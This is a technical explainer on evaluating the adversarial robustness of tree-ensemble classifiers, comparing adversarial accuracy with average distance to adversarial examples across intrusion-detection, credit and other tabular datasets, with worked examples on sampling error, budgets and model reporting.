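### An exact check on intrusion detectors

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies an exact fixed-budget check to models that detect attacks in network traffic. It uses a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public benchmark of network flows, each summarizing one connection between two machines. A random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees learned to separate benign flows from six families of attack, such as port scans and password guessing.

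Zaro set each model's alarm threshold to give false alarms on about 1 per cent of benign flows, then measured the share of attack flows that the model still detected after an attacker altered them. This measure covers only attack flows, so it differs from adversarial accuracy over all test points. It accounts for attackers who want to go unnoticed, but not for those who alter harmless traffic to flood the operator with false alarms.

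The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, mainly those describing what the attacker's own machine sends, such as the number, size and timing of its packets. The server's replies and the protocol flags stayed fixed. Zaro measured the budget on standardized logarithms of the features, so it isn't comparable with a budget measured on features scaled from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker change a typical feature by a factor of about 1.9, and a budget of 0.5 by a factor of about five. Zaro regards 0.5 as a stress test, not a realistic attack.

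Heuristic attacks had little effect. One, a tree-aware search, tried values just above and below the model's thresholds, but both models still detected 99.7 per cent of the flows at a budget of 0.2. The search changed one feature at a time, so it could have missed attacks that need several changes at once. Zaro therefore ran Kantchelian and colleagues' mixed-integer program on up to 200 flows per attack family for each of five random seeds. A flow counted as certified if the solver proved that no allowed change could make the model miss it.

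| Model | Budget | Certified detection, at least | Certified detection, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| XGBoost | 0.2 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random forest | 0.5 | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| XGBoost | 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |

Across all runs, the solver found 55 successful evasions and left 49 flows undecided. Some searches ran out of time, and in others the solver returned an altered flow that the real model still detected. Zaro rightly didn't count these flows as safe, because a faulty solution doesn't prove that no evasion exists.

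The exact and heuristic results are slightly inconsistent. The tree-aware search reduced XGBoost's detection to 99.7 per cent at a budget of 0.2, but the exact check certified 100.0 per cent. That is impossible if both used the same flows and limits, because a flow that an attacker can hide can't be certified. The two runs may have used different flows. The heuristic search may also have exceeded the budget when it rounded whole-number features after changing them. Zaro doesn't discuss the discrepancy. It is only about 0.3 percentage points, so detection is high either way, but it exceeds the width of either interval at that budget.

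Many of the altered flows in the heuristic attacks could not occur in real traffic. For example, their bytes per second didn't match their total bytes and duration. The exact search didn't enforce such relations either, so some of the 55 evasions may be impossible in practice. Its certificates still hold, because if no altered flow within the budget evades the model, no realistic one does.

Zaro had not expected the tree ensembles to hold up so well and suggests, without testing it, that many of their splits may use features the attacker can't change. The data split probably helped too, because nearly identical flows from one attack session could appear in both the training and test sets. When Zaro trained on earlier flows and tested on later ones, heuristic attacks with budgets up to 0.2 lowered detection to 98.5 per cent for the random forest and 98.2 per cent for XGBoost. Zaro did not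 run an exact search on this split.

The models did much worse on new kinds of attack. Zaro retrained them with each attack family left out in turn and measured how often they detected that family, at the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Averaged over the six families, the random forest detected 76.2 per cent of these flows and XGBoost 40.2 per cent. XGBoost detected only 9.7 per cent of port scans and 4.2 per cent of password-guessing flows. The results also varied with the random seed. The random forest detected more than 80 per cent of port scans with two of the seeds and about a quarter with the other three.

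A fixed-budget check covers only a small box around each known attack, and a new kind of attack may lie far outside all the boxes. The two ensembles had almost the same certified detection, but their detection rates on unseen attack families differed by 36 points. On a second dataset, the random forest detected 83.3 per cent of unseen attacks and XGBoost 71.0 per cent, although both detected more than 99 per cent of known attacks under heuristic perturbation. Zaro recommends reporting results for perturbed known attacks separately from results for unseen attacks.

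## Comparing models and defences fairly

Researchers usually measure robustness to compare models, for example to show that a robustly trained ensemble withstands attacks better than an ordinary one. Such a comparison can mislead even when every distance is exact, because the evaluator may have scored the models on different points or on too few, and because a model can gain robustness by becoming less accurate.

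### How errors can raise the average

Because empirical robustness averages only over correctly classified points, misclassifying the most vulnerable points can raise a model's score. Suppose model M1 classifies ten test points correctly, and the nearest adversarial example is 0.20 away for eight of them and 0.02 away for the other two. Model M2 is the same, except that it misclassifies those two. M2's empirical robustness is 0.20, compared with 0.164 for M1, although M2 is less accurate.

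| | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Adversarial accuracy at 0.1 | 80% | 80% |
| Empirical robustness (each model's correct points) | 0.164 | 0.20 |
| Average over points both models get right | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average over all points, errors counted as zero | 0.164 | 0.16 |

M2 does worse than M1 on two points and better on none, yet its empirical robustness is 22 per cent higher. The models have the same adversarial accuracy at 0.1, because M1 misclassifies the two points when they are attacked and M2 misclassifies them even without an attack.

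Leaving out misclassified points probably biases the result by removing more small distances than large ones, because points near the boundary between two classes are both easy to attack and easy to misclassify.

One remedy is to average only over points that both models classify correctly. In the example this gives a tie, which is accurate for those points because the models are equally robust on them. However, the ranking of two models can then depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose model U has distances of 0.20, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 on four points, and model V has 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20. V is ahead, with an average of 0.15 against 0.125. If a third model misclassifies the last two points and the evaluator drops them for all models, U is ahead, with an average of 0.20 against 0.10.

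Counting errors as zero avoids this, because each model's average then depends only on that model. M1 scores 0.164 and M2 scores 0.16. The gap is small because two correct answers at a distance of 0.02 add only 0.004 to M1's average. A reader who saw only these averages would not guess that M2 is wrong on a fifth of the points, so a report should give the ordinary accuracy alongside whichever average it uses.

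### The constant classifier as a baseline

A model that always predicts the same class, such as one that denies every loan, has an adversarial accuracy equal to that class's share of the test points, whatever the attacker's budget. The largest class's share is therefore a useful baseline. If a model scores below it at some budget, always predicting the largest class would be more accurate against an attacker with that budget.

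With two classes, always predicting the most common class gives an accuracy of at least 50 per cent. Of the 14 ordinary trees that Vos and Verwer attacked with a budget of 0.1, five scored below 50 per cent. On the sonar data, even the robust trees failed to beat this baseline. GROOT reached 43.2 per cent and the best competing method reached 50.0 per cent.

Gerlach and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as the share of samples whose prediction stays the same under every change within the budget. This definition omits the true label, so read literally it gives a constant classifier 100 per cent. They probably mean to count only correct predictions, because they also define an attack's success rate as one minus the ratio of adversarial accuracy to accuracy. Under the literal reading, a constant classifier that is right on 60 per cent of the points would give a success rate of 1 − 1/0.6,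 an impossible minus 67 per cent.

Average distance is undefined for a constant classifier, so that classifier can't serve as a baseline, and it can be very large for a classifier that is almost constant. Yang and colleagues' defence, adversarial pruning, removes training points until points of different classes are at least a chosen distance apart. In one test on diabetes data, they set this distance to 1, the full range of a feature, so hardly any points of the smaller class could remain. Pruning raised the average distance of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the label of the closest training point, from 0.035 to 0.375, while accuracy fell only from 69.5 to 66.0 per cent.

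The classifier was probably almost constant, so this trade is less impressive than it looks. Pruning left 370 of the 568 training points. If nearly all of them belonged to one class, that class made up about 65 per cent of the original data, and always predicting it would have been about as accurate as using this classifier. Yang and colleagues gave this classifier a score of 10.7, but they printed a dash instead of a distance for a related classifier that takes a vote among the three closest training points, because it predicted only one label at this setting.

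### Robust training measured by distance

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of robust training by average distance. At each split, the method assumes that an attacker can push nearby training points across the threshold, and it chooses the split with the best worst-case score. Computing the true worst case would take too long, so the version for boosted trees checks only four cases: no points move, all nearby points move left, all move right, or they swap sides.

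One experiment on covtype, the forest cover dataset, used 200 boosted trees trained with a budget of 0.2. The average distance rose from 0.055 for the ordinary model to 0.073 for the robust one, while accuracy fell from 93.0 to 89.4 per cent. The lost accuracy doesn't explain the gain, because the robust model is still ahead when misclassified examples count as zero distance, with an average of about 0.065 against 0.051.

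These averages also limit how many points can withstand a change of 0.2, the training budget. By Markov's inequality, at most 0.073/0.2, or about 37 per cent, of the correctly classified points that Chen and colleagues attacked can do so, which is about a third of all test points. The true share may be lower still, because their attack can overestimate distances. A reader told that the model was trained for a budget of 0.2 and became a third more robust might expect much better protection at that budget.

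The size of the gain depends on which two models the evaluator pairs. Chen and colleagues also report results for smaller numbers of trees:

| Trees | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: average distance | Robust: accuracy | Robust: average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82.8% | 0.066 | 77.5% | 0.125 |
| 100 | 89.1% | 0.060 | 85.8% | 0.079 |
| 200 | 93.0% | 0.055 | 89.4% | 0.073 |

Robust training increases the distance by 89 per cent when both models have 20 trees, and by 33 per cent when both have 200. But the robust model with 200 trees has almost the same accuracy as the ordinary model with 100, and its distance is 22 per cent greater. This last comparison suits someone who needs about 89 per cent accuracy and can use more trees, while comparing models with equal numbers of trees suits someone with a fixed limit on model size.

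Differences in tree depth can also make a comparison unfair. On some datasets, Chen and colleagues gave the robust models deeper trees to bring their accuracy close to that of the ordinary models. For separating handwritten 2s from 6s, the robust trees had a depth of six and the ordinary ones four. Depth alone could therefore explain the difference in robustness. However, Chen and colleagues also tested ordinary models of various depths on the full set of digits, and none was nearly as robust as the robust models.

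### Robust training measured by adversarial accuracy

When Vos and Verwer tested single trees at a budget of 0.1, robust training nearly tripled adversarial accuracy on the breast-cancer data. But on haberman, a dataset about survival after breast-cancer surgery, the ordinary tree and the robust GROOT tree both scored 72.2 per cent.

Vos and Verwer explain that features whose samples lie more than 0.1 apart are enough to predict haberman well. The details suggest that the attacker couldn't change any prediction. The ordinary tree, the GROOT tree and a tree trained with Chen and colleagues' method have the same score to three digits and the same standard deviation. The three features in the public dataset (the patient's age, the year of the operation and the number of affected lymph nodes) are all whole numbers. Vos and Verwer don't say whether they rescaled them to the range from 0 to 1.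 If they didn't, a budget of 0.1 can't move a whole number past a threshold halfway to the next one. The robust methods would then have built much the same tree as ordinary training, because no attack could change a prediction.

In that case, 72.2 per cent is the tree's ordinary accuracy. In the public dataset, 225 of the 306 patients survived for at least five years, so always predicting survival would do better, at 73.5 per cent. Vos and Verwer report ordinary accuracy only as an average over all 14 datasets. Separate figures for each dataset would show whether the attack on haberman had any effect.

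### Whether the two metrics agree in practice

Checking whether the two metrics rank real ensembles the same way requires computing both on the same models. Chen and colleagues' results tables give distances but no adversarial accuracy, while Vos and Verwer report adversarial accuracy and reject average distance. Yang and colleagues report average distances and also plot accuracy against the size of the perturbation for the same kinds of classifier, including random forests. Readers can compare the rankings only by eye, however, because the accuracies appear only in charts. For the forests, both the curves and the averages come from an approximate attack.

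More recent work hasn't settled the question. Zaro measures detection at fixed budgets, and Gerlach and colleagues judge robust forests by adversarial accuracy. Their search for a suitable budget stores the smallest successful change found so far for every test point, which is a first step towards finding the distance to the closest adversarial example. Devos and colleagues found the closest adversarial examples for XGBoost models, ordinary random forests and GROOT forests. The distances to these examples and the models' accuracies are enough to compute both metrics, but Devos and colleagues needed the examples only to test their detector.

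Combining results from different papers is risky. "Breast-cancer" refers to a dataset with 683 samples and 10 features in Chen and colleagues' paper, but to one with 569 samples and 30 features in Vos and Verwer's. Their diabetes datasets do have the same size and number of features, but the two metrics seem to disagree sharply on them. Robust training raised a single tree's average distance from 0.060 to 0.203 in Chen and colleagues' paper, while the same kind of training raised adversarial accuracy at 0.1 only from 72.0 to 72.9 per cent in Vos and Verwer's.

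However, these results can't come from similar trees under the same attack. Chen and colleagues' ordinary tree had an accuracy of 74.7 per cent and an exact average distance of 0.060. By Markov's inequality, at most about 45 per cent of all test points could withstand a change of 0.1, far fewer than the 72.0 per cent that Vos and Verwer report. The two papers' trees differed slightly in depth and splitting rule, but unscaled features would more easily explain a gap this large. The apparent disagreement is therefore not evidence about the metrics.

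### Defence scores are ratios

Yang and colleagues rate a defence by its defence score, the average distance for the defended classifier divided by the average distance for the undefended one. A score of 2 means that the nearest adversarial examples are twice as far away on average. They compared Chen and colleagues' robust splitting with their own pruning, using an exact attack for single trees and an approximate one for forests:

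| Model and dataset | Robust splitting | Adversarial pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, cancer | 1.54 | 1.26 |
| Random forest, forest cover | 1.01 | 2.13 |
| Single tree, cancer | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| Single tree, forest cover | 2.73 | 4.51 |

For random forests, robust splitting is better on the cancer data and pruning is better on forest cover. On the cancer data, the ranking of the two defences also differs between a forest and a single tree. Pruning scores higher for forests on seven of the nine datasets, so it is reasonable to try it first, but it may not be better on new data.

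A ratio also doesn't show how robust the undefended model was. The undefended forest's average distance was 0.383 on the cancer data and 0.214 on forest cover. Pruning's defence scores on these datasets are 1.26 and 2.13, so the pruned forests' average distances were almost the same, at about 0.48 and 0.46. Averaging such scores over datasets would reward a defence mainly for the cases in which the undefended model was weak. If a report gives both distances, readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

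### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a different score. If a share $p$ of $n$ independent test points is safe, the usual 95 per cent margin is about

$$\pm\, 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 75 per cent measured on 100 points, the margin of error is 8.5 percentage points either way. Halving it takes four times as many points. With 5,000 points, which Chen and colleagues used for most of their larger datasets, the margin is 1.2 percentage points.

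Small datasets provide little evidence for ranking methods with similar scores. On data from 195 voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, Vos and Verwer print GROOT's 82.6 per cent in bold as the best result, but a method called TREANT scored 82.1 per cent, a difference of one recording.

Gerlach and colleagues' budgets make this problem worse. An attack within them changes only about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct predictions, so a robust model with the same accuracy can keep at most that extra tenth. Their wine dataset has 178 samples, with a fifth of them, about 36, in the test set, so the robust model can gain at most three or four correct predictions there.

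The margin also assumes that the points are independent. In Zaro's network data, flows from the same attack session are almost identical, so a thousand flows may carry much less information than a thousand unrelated ones. The true margin is then wider than the calculated one.

### Testing both models on the same points

Some test points are hard for every model and others are easy. If two models are tested on different points, part of the difference between their scores is due to chance. Testing both on the same points removes much of this chance variation.

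Suppose an evaluator tests models R and S on the same 100 points at one budget:

| | S is safe | S fails |
|---|---|---|
| R is safe | 70 | 10 |
| R fails | 2 | 18 |

R's adversarial accuracy is 80 per cent and S's is 72, a difference of eight points. If the scores came from two separate samples of 100, the margin on that difference would be 11.8 points, and S might well be the better model. But the 88 points on which the models agree say nothing about which is more robust. Let $b$ be the number of points that only R withstands and $c$ the number that only S withstands. The margin for paired results is

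$$\pm\, \frac{1.96}{n} \sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 10$ and $c = 2$, this is 6.6 points, so the data favour R.

McNemar's test uses the same idea. If the models were equally robust, each of the 12 points on which they differ would be equally likely to favour R or S. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would then have a probability of about 4 per cent.

Zaro applies this test to one model at a time, comparing its detection of the original attack flows with its detection of the altered ones. There are 360 tests across all models, attacks, budgets and random seeds. Even if no attack had any effect, up to 18 tests could be expected to appear significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance, so Zaro uses a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests. At that threshold, no attack significantly changed the random forest's detection at any budget. Comparisons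 of many defences on many datasets need a similar correction.

To compare average distances, the evaluator can subtract one model's distance from the other's at each test point and calculate the margin of error from those differences. If a few very large distances dominate the averages, it is safer to resample the test points many times with replacement, keeping both models' distances for each point together, and measure how much the difference between the averages varies.

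Yang and colleagues drew a separate 100 correctly classified test points for each classifier, so their comparisons are not paired. Even if two classifiers are right on the same 160 of the 200 test points, two such draws share only about 62 points on average. Defence scores close to 1, such as the 1.01 for robust splitting on forest cover, could therefore be due as much to which points were drawn as to the defence.

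Methods should also be compared on the same datasets. Gerlach and colleagues allowed each method 48 hours per dataset for training, tuning and verification, and some methods could not finish on the three largest datasets. Averaging each method's results over only the datasets it completed would compare slow methods on the smaller datasets with fast methods on all of them.

Pairing the test points does not remove the randomness in training, so a second run of the same defence may produce a better or worse model. Gerlach and colleagues repeated their experiments seven times with the same test set, which shows how much the results vary between runs but not how much they depend on those particular test points. Vos and Verwer instead divided each dataset into five parts and tested on each part in turn, training on the rest. Their standard deviations mix both kinds of variation and describe the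 spread of results across the five parts, not the error of their average.

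## Choosing the metric for the purpose

People who measure robustness usually have a decision to make, and a metric that suits one decision may be useless for another.

| Purpose | What to measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject a model against a known attacker | Adversarial accuracy at the attacker's limits | Count undecided points as failures |
| Compare attack algorithms | Average distance (smaller is better) | Use one model and one set of points |
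| Compare defences without an agreed budget | Robustness curve, or median and capped average | Count misclassified points as zero |
| Check a model trained for a given budget | Adversarial accuracy at, below and above that budget | Don't assume it improves everywhere |
| Find fragile predictions | The distance for each input | Don't average |
| Set a budget | The attacker's real limits, then measured distances | Check the result on the final model |

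### Accepting a model against a known attacker

A bank might require that at least 85 per cent of a model's decisions stay correct when applicants change their figures by up to 0.02. Adversarial accuracy at 0.02 measures this directly. Average distance is unsuitable because it may be higher for the model that fails more often at that budget, as with models P and Q. The bank should compare its requirement with the proven lower end of the interval, since any undecided point may be vulnerable. It should also allow for sampling error, because a measured 86 per cent on 1,000 test points has a margin of about two points either way, and the true figure could be below 85.

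Adversarial accuracy treats every input as an attack, but most applicants may be honest. Vos and Verwer's GROOT has a setting $\rho$ for the share of malicious samples that attempt evasion, and an evaluator can use the same idea. If a share $\rho$ of all applicants manipulate their figures, the expected accuracy is

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{Acc} + \rho\,\mathrm{AA}_\varepsilon$$

On German credit data, Gerlach and colleagues trained one forest on data with random noise added and another with robust splitting. The noisy forest had an accuracy of 78 per cent and an adversarial accuracy of 50 per cent, against 74 and 71 per cent for the robust one. If applicants who cheat are otherwise as easy to classify as everyone else, the noisy forest makes more correct decisions when fewer than about 16 per cent of applicants cheat, and the robust forest does when more cheat. That threshold is approximate because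 the test set had only about 200 applicants.

### Comparing attacks and comparing defences

When two attacks are run on the same model and test points, the better attack is the one that finds adversarial examples at a smaller average distance. Adversarial accuracy is less sensitive to this difference, because at a large budget both attacks may succeed on every point even if one makes changes twice as large as the other.

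If an attack finds no adversarial example for some points, the evaluator can't drop them from the average distance, because an attack that succeeds only on the easiest points would then have the smallest average. With features scaled from 0 to 1, counting each failure as a distance of 1 avoids this problem.

Two attacks can also find similar distances that are both far from the exact value, so their agreement does not confirm either result. Yang and colleagues attacked a single tree trained on Australian credit data with an older heuristic and with an attack that only queries the model. The average distances were 0.140 and 0.139, about twice the exact average of 0.070.

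The robustness curve is the best way to compare defences when nobody has agreed on a budget. Many papers instead report how much a defence increases the average distance. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested a new robust training method on four benchmark datasets. For boosted trees, the average distance was 2.78 times that of ordinary training and 1.25 times that of the earlier robust splitting method. For random forests, the factors were 3.52 and 1.7. These ratios are evidence that an attacker needs larger changes on average, but a bank can't use them to work out how many decisions would survive a change of 0.02.

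For the forests, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained 120 models with different depths and numbers of trees, then kept the one with the highest validation accuracy for each training method. This is fairer than using one size for all methods, because a robust method may need deeper trees to reach the same accuracy.

### Checking a model at and around its training budget

Training a model to withstand attacks at a budget of 0.3 may protect it at that budget yet make it less robust at smaller ones. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) generated adversarial examples at 0.3 with Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's scores, and retrained models with one such example added for every four original training points. This was too aggressive for a random forest on phishing data and reduced its robustness at moderate budgets. A test at 0.3 alone could have missed the damage, so an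 evaluator should also test at least one smaller budget. Testing a larger one shows how quickly protection declines beyond the training budget.

Training for a larger budget doesn't reliably make a model more robust. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained 19 models to detect spam links on Twitter, allowing larger changes during training generally lowered accuracy and raised false alarms, but didn't always make the model harder to evade. Gerlach and colleagues therefore treat the training budget as a setting to tune, like tree depth, and keep the test budget fixed.

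### Finding fragile predictions

A loan officer who wants to know which decisions to double-check needs the distance for each applicant. The correct decision for a new applicant is still unknown, so the relevant distance is to the nearest change of prediction. Showing the adversarial example in ordinary units also helps. If incomes run from 0 to 200,000 euros and seniority from 0 to 40 years, the approved applicant at (0.56, 0.45) would lose the loan with about 12,000 euros less income and two years less seniority.

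The distance shows only how much the decision depends on small differences in the input, not whether the decision is right.

*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2022) describes how to automate such checks. The method first identifies a part of the input space where no allowed attack can change the model's prediction. The classifier answers as usual inside that part and elsewhere returns a label meaning that no reliable prediction is possible, in which case a person could take over. The share of test points that this classifier still answers correctly is a lower bound on the original model's adversarial accuracy.

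### The equal-cost objection

Vos and Verwer rejected average distance because it "assumes features can perturb arbitrarily and with equal cost". Some features are often harder to change than others. Chen, Wang and colleagues note that buying new domain names is cheaper for a spammer than renting new servers, and that it is easier to remove a signature from malware than to add one from Microsoft.

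An example with four data points and two features shows the consequences. A split chosen to resist an ordinary l-infinity attacker classifies three of the four points correctly under such attacks. But if one feature is easier to change than the other, and easier to raise than to lower, a realistic attacker can get another point misclassified, leaving only two correct. A different split, chosen with those differences in mind, classifies all four correctly with or without an attack.

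The l-infinity attacker in this example has a fixed budget, so assuming equal costs distorts adversarial accuracy too.

Both metrics can do without that assumption. Let $w_i$ be the change to feature $i$ that costs the attacker one unit of effort, and define

$$d_w(x, x') = \max_i \frac{|x'_i - x_i|}{w_i}$$

Adversarial accuracy then uses a budget of effort, and average distance becomes average effort. If an attacker can't change a feature, the search keeps it at its original value. If raising a feature takes less effort than lowering it, $w_i$ takes a different value in each direction. When both directions take the same effort, dividing each feature and its thresholds by $w_i$ turns this measure into the ordinary l-infinity distance, so existing software works unchanged.

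The loan model rightly rejects two applicants, Ana and Ben. Ana has a scaled income of 0.48 and a seniority of 0.10, and Ben has 0.35 and 0.34. Either would get the loan by raising income to 0.5 or seniority to 0.4. Suppose the bank checks income more carefully than seniority, so that overstating income by 4,000 euros (0.02) takes as much effort as inventing four years of seniority (0.10).

| Applicant | Extra income needed | Extra seniority needed | l-infinity distance | Least effort |
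|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.02 (4,000 euros) | 0.30 (12 years) | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Ben | 0.15 (30,000 euros) | 0.06 (2.4 years) | 0.06 | 0.6 |

Ana's rejection is more fragile than Ben's when measured by l-infinity distance, but less fragile when measured by effort. An attack with a uniform budget of 0.05 succeeds for Ana and fails for Ben, while one with an effort budget of 0.8 succeeds only for Ben. If the bank verified every income, Ana would have to invent 12 years of seniority and the minimum effort she needs would rise to 3, while Ben's would stay at 0.6.

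The word "arbitrarily" in the objection is harder to answer. Few people could pass off 12 invented years of seniority, so a defence that raised Ana's requirement to 16 years would stop almost no additional attackers, yet it would raise the average. Capping the measured effort at the largest plausible value fixes this, but weights don't.

The maximum in the formula also counts only the attacker's largest change and ignores all the others. This is reasonable if each feature has its own limit, but less so if the attacker has a fixed sum of money to spend. Kantchelian and colleagues' mixed-integer program can minimize any linear cost, and Chen, Wang and colleagues used it to find the lowest total cost of evading their Twitter models. Their best model had an evasion cost 10.6 times that of a model trained in the ordinary way.

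### Setting a budget from what attackers can do

The best budgets are based on knowledge of the application. For each feature, the evaluator determines whether an attacker can change it, in which direction and by how much, then converts that amount to the model's scale. If exact figures are unavailable, Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest rating the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, and allowing larger changes where the cost is lower.

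Suppose the bank decides that applicants could overstate income by at most 0.02 and seniority by at most 0.10, but the software accepts only one budget for all features. Two runs can still bound the adversarial accuracy under the bank's limits. A uniform budget of 0.10 includes every change applicants can make, so adversarial accuracy at 0.10 is a lower bound. If the search allows only upward changes, applicants can make every change within a uniform budget of 0.02, so adversarial accuracy at 0.02 is an upper bound.

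### Setting a budget from measured distances

Without such knowledge, an evaluator can look for a budget at which an ordinary model begins to fail. If the distances for correctly classified points are already available, their tenth percentile is the budget at which the model loses about a tenth of its correct predictions.

Gerlach and colleagues find this budget without computing every distance. They aim for a tenth because they expect detectors to flag larger changes. Their search works as follows:

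1. Train an ordinary random forest on 80 per cent of the data and guess a budget.
2. For each remaining point, ask an exact solver whether an adversarial example exists within the budget.
3. Calculate the share of correct predictions that the attack overturns.
4. Use this share to choose the next budget, and repeat.

The software chooses the next budget with the Newton–Raphson method, which extrapolates from the slope of the success rate. If this doesn't converge after some steps, the software interpolates between the two best budgets on either side of the target. It doesn't retest points already found to be vulnerable. The search stops when the success rate is within two percentage points of the target or when two budgets differ by about a millionth.

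The six datasets have between 178 and 10,000 samples, after Gerlach and colleagues reduced the three largest. The budgets in the table are averages over ten runs. The last column gives the share of accuracy lost in a later experiment, calculated from the median results. In that experiment, they tuned new ordinary forests for both accuracy and adversarial accuracy and attacked them with the same budgets.

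| Dataset | Budget | Standard deviation | Accuracy lost by later forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.06 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Wine | 0.05 | 0.01 | 11% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Microsoft malware | 0.007 | 0.005 | 29% |
| Adult (census incomes) | 0.0033 | 0.0009 | 1% |
| IEEE-CIS fraud | 0.000152 | 0.000003 | 87% |

The target was 10 per cent, and only wine and ionosphere stayed close to it. Gerlach and colleagues suggest that tuning for robustness may have helped the later forests, which would explain the small losses on the credit and census data. Tuning can't explain the fraud data, where adversarial accuracy was 10 per cent and ordinary accuracy was 77 per cent. The later forests may have had a different size, or the success rate may rise so steeply near this budget that small differences between forests change it a lot. Either way, a budget that barely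 affects one forest can greatly reduce another's accuracy, so it needs to be checked on the model under test.

Gerlach and colleagues also ran the search on forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9. On the census, credit and fraud data, deeper trees led to smaller budgets, which suggests that deeper forests are easier to attack. The ionosphere data showed no clear pattern. Once a forest had enough trees, adding more had little or no effect on the budget, but the solver's running time rose steeply with both depth and number of trees. An evaluator could therefore search with a tenth of the trees at close to the final depth. Gerlach and colleagues estimate that this would be 10 to more than 1,000 times as fast, but they haven't yet tested it as a complete procedure.

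A budget found this way reflects the weakness of the baseline model, so a more fragile baseline gives a smaller budget and an easier test. It is reasonable for comparing defences on the same data, but it can't justify deploying a model because it doesn't measure an attacker's strength.

### What neither metric covers

Both metrics describe only the neighbourhoods of the test points, so slightly different test points could give a different result. Calzavara and colleagues give the example of a small tree evaluated on two almost identical test sets of ten points. Its accuracy is 90 per cent on both, but its adversarial accuracy is 70 per cent on one and 40 per cent on the other.

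Resilience is a stricter measure. A test point is resilient if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed attack and no allowed attack can change the model's prediction at any other input in a small neighbourhood around it. A test set's resilience is the share of its points that are resilient, which is 40 per cent for both sets in the example.

For an l-infinity attacker who can change every feature, resilience is, apart from ties, the same as adversarial accuracy at a budget of $\varepsilon + \eta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the attack budget and $\eta$ is the size of the neighbourhood, also in l-infinity distance. Moving to a neighbour and then attacking it can reach exactly the inputs within $\varepsilon + \eta$ of the test point. If the prediction is the same throughout that box, no attack on any neighbour can change it. If the prediction differs at some point in the box, an attack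 can reach that point from a neighbour on the straight line between it and the test point. An evaluator can therefore read resilience off the robustness curve without new software. For example, the three-stump ensemble has an adversarial accuracy of 50 per cent at a budget of 0.07. With a neighbourhood of 0.05, its resilience is its adversarial accuracy at 0.12, which is 25 per cent.

In their experiments, Calzavara and colleagues let the attacker change only one feature, so this shortcut doesn't apply. They made 100 new test sets, each time replacing every test point with a random neighbour. For an ordinary forest of seven trees on breast-cancer data, adversarial accuracy ranged from 90.4 to 95.6 per cent across these test sets, while accuracy ranged only from 94.1 to 95.6 per cent.

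Resilience can be far lower than adversarial accuracy. On readings from electric motors, a single tree of depth five had an accuracy of 100 per cent and an adversarial accuracy of 93.3 per cent, but a resilience of only about 40 per cent. Resilience is a guaranteed minimum that allows for the worst case at every point at once, so it doesn't predict the result on another test set. For a forest of seven trees on the same data, none of the 100 alternative test sets gave less than 98.5 per cent, although picking the worst sampled neighbour of every point gave 93.5 per cent.

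The general method is also slow. With 20 threads, analysing nine trees of depth three took seconds, but analysing 17 took about 16 minutes. Early tests on handwritten digits suggest that the method may not scale to data with many features.

Impossible inputs, such as an application whose total income differs from the sum of its parts, make a model look less robust than it is. The effect may be small, since enforcing consistency between features hardly changed detection in Zaro's intrusion-detection study.

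New kinds of attack, the weak point of Zaro's otherwise robust ensembles, need a separate test.

### A model report

A short report can give both metrics and everything a reader needs to interpret them. The example below is for an invented loan model with 12 features.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | XGBoost, 200 trees of depth six |
| Scaling | Each feature from 0 to 1; incomes above 200,000 euros count as 200,000 |
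| Changeable features | Five of 12, including income and seniority, in both directions |
| Distance | l-infinity, with equal cost for all five features |
| Method | Fast attack, then binary search with an exact verifier, up to a distance of 0.20 |
| Time limit | 60 seconds per query; 12 points have only upper and lower bounds |
| Points counted | 1,000 random test applicants from both classes; errors have distance zero |
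| Largest class | 64.0% |
| Ordinary accuracy | 88.0% |
| Adversarial accuracy at 0.01 | 81.0% |
| Adversarial accuracy at 0.02 | 72.0 to 72.4% |
| Adversarial accuracy at 0.05 | 51.5 to 52.4% |
| Median distance, all points | 0.052 to 0.054 |
| Mean distance, all points, capped at 0.20 | 0.071 to 0.072 |
| Mean distance, correct points only, capped at 0.20 | 0.081 to 0.082 |
| Sampling error of the percentages | Two to three points either way |

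The ranges come from the 12 points without exact distances. The cap is there because, with seven features fixed, some distances may be infinite.

If applicants can shift their figures by at most 0.02 (4,000 euros of income or about ten months of seniority), the model still gets at least 72 per cent of its decisions right in this test. The bank requires 85 per cent, so it should reject the model. At 0.05, the model does worse than one that gives every applicant the more common answer. The mean of 0.081 over correct points is larger than all three budgets, so a reader who saw only that figure might have expected the model to pass.
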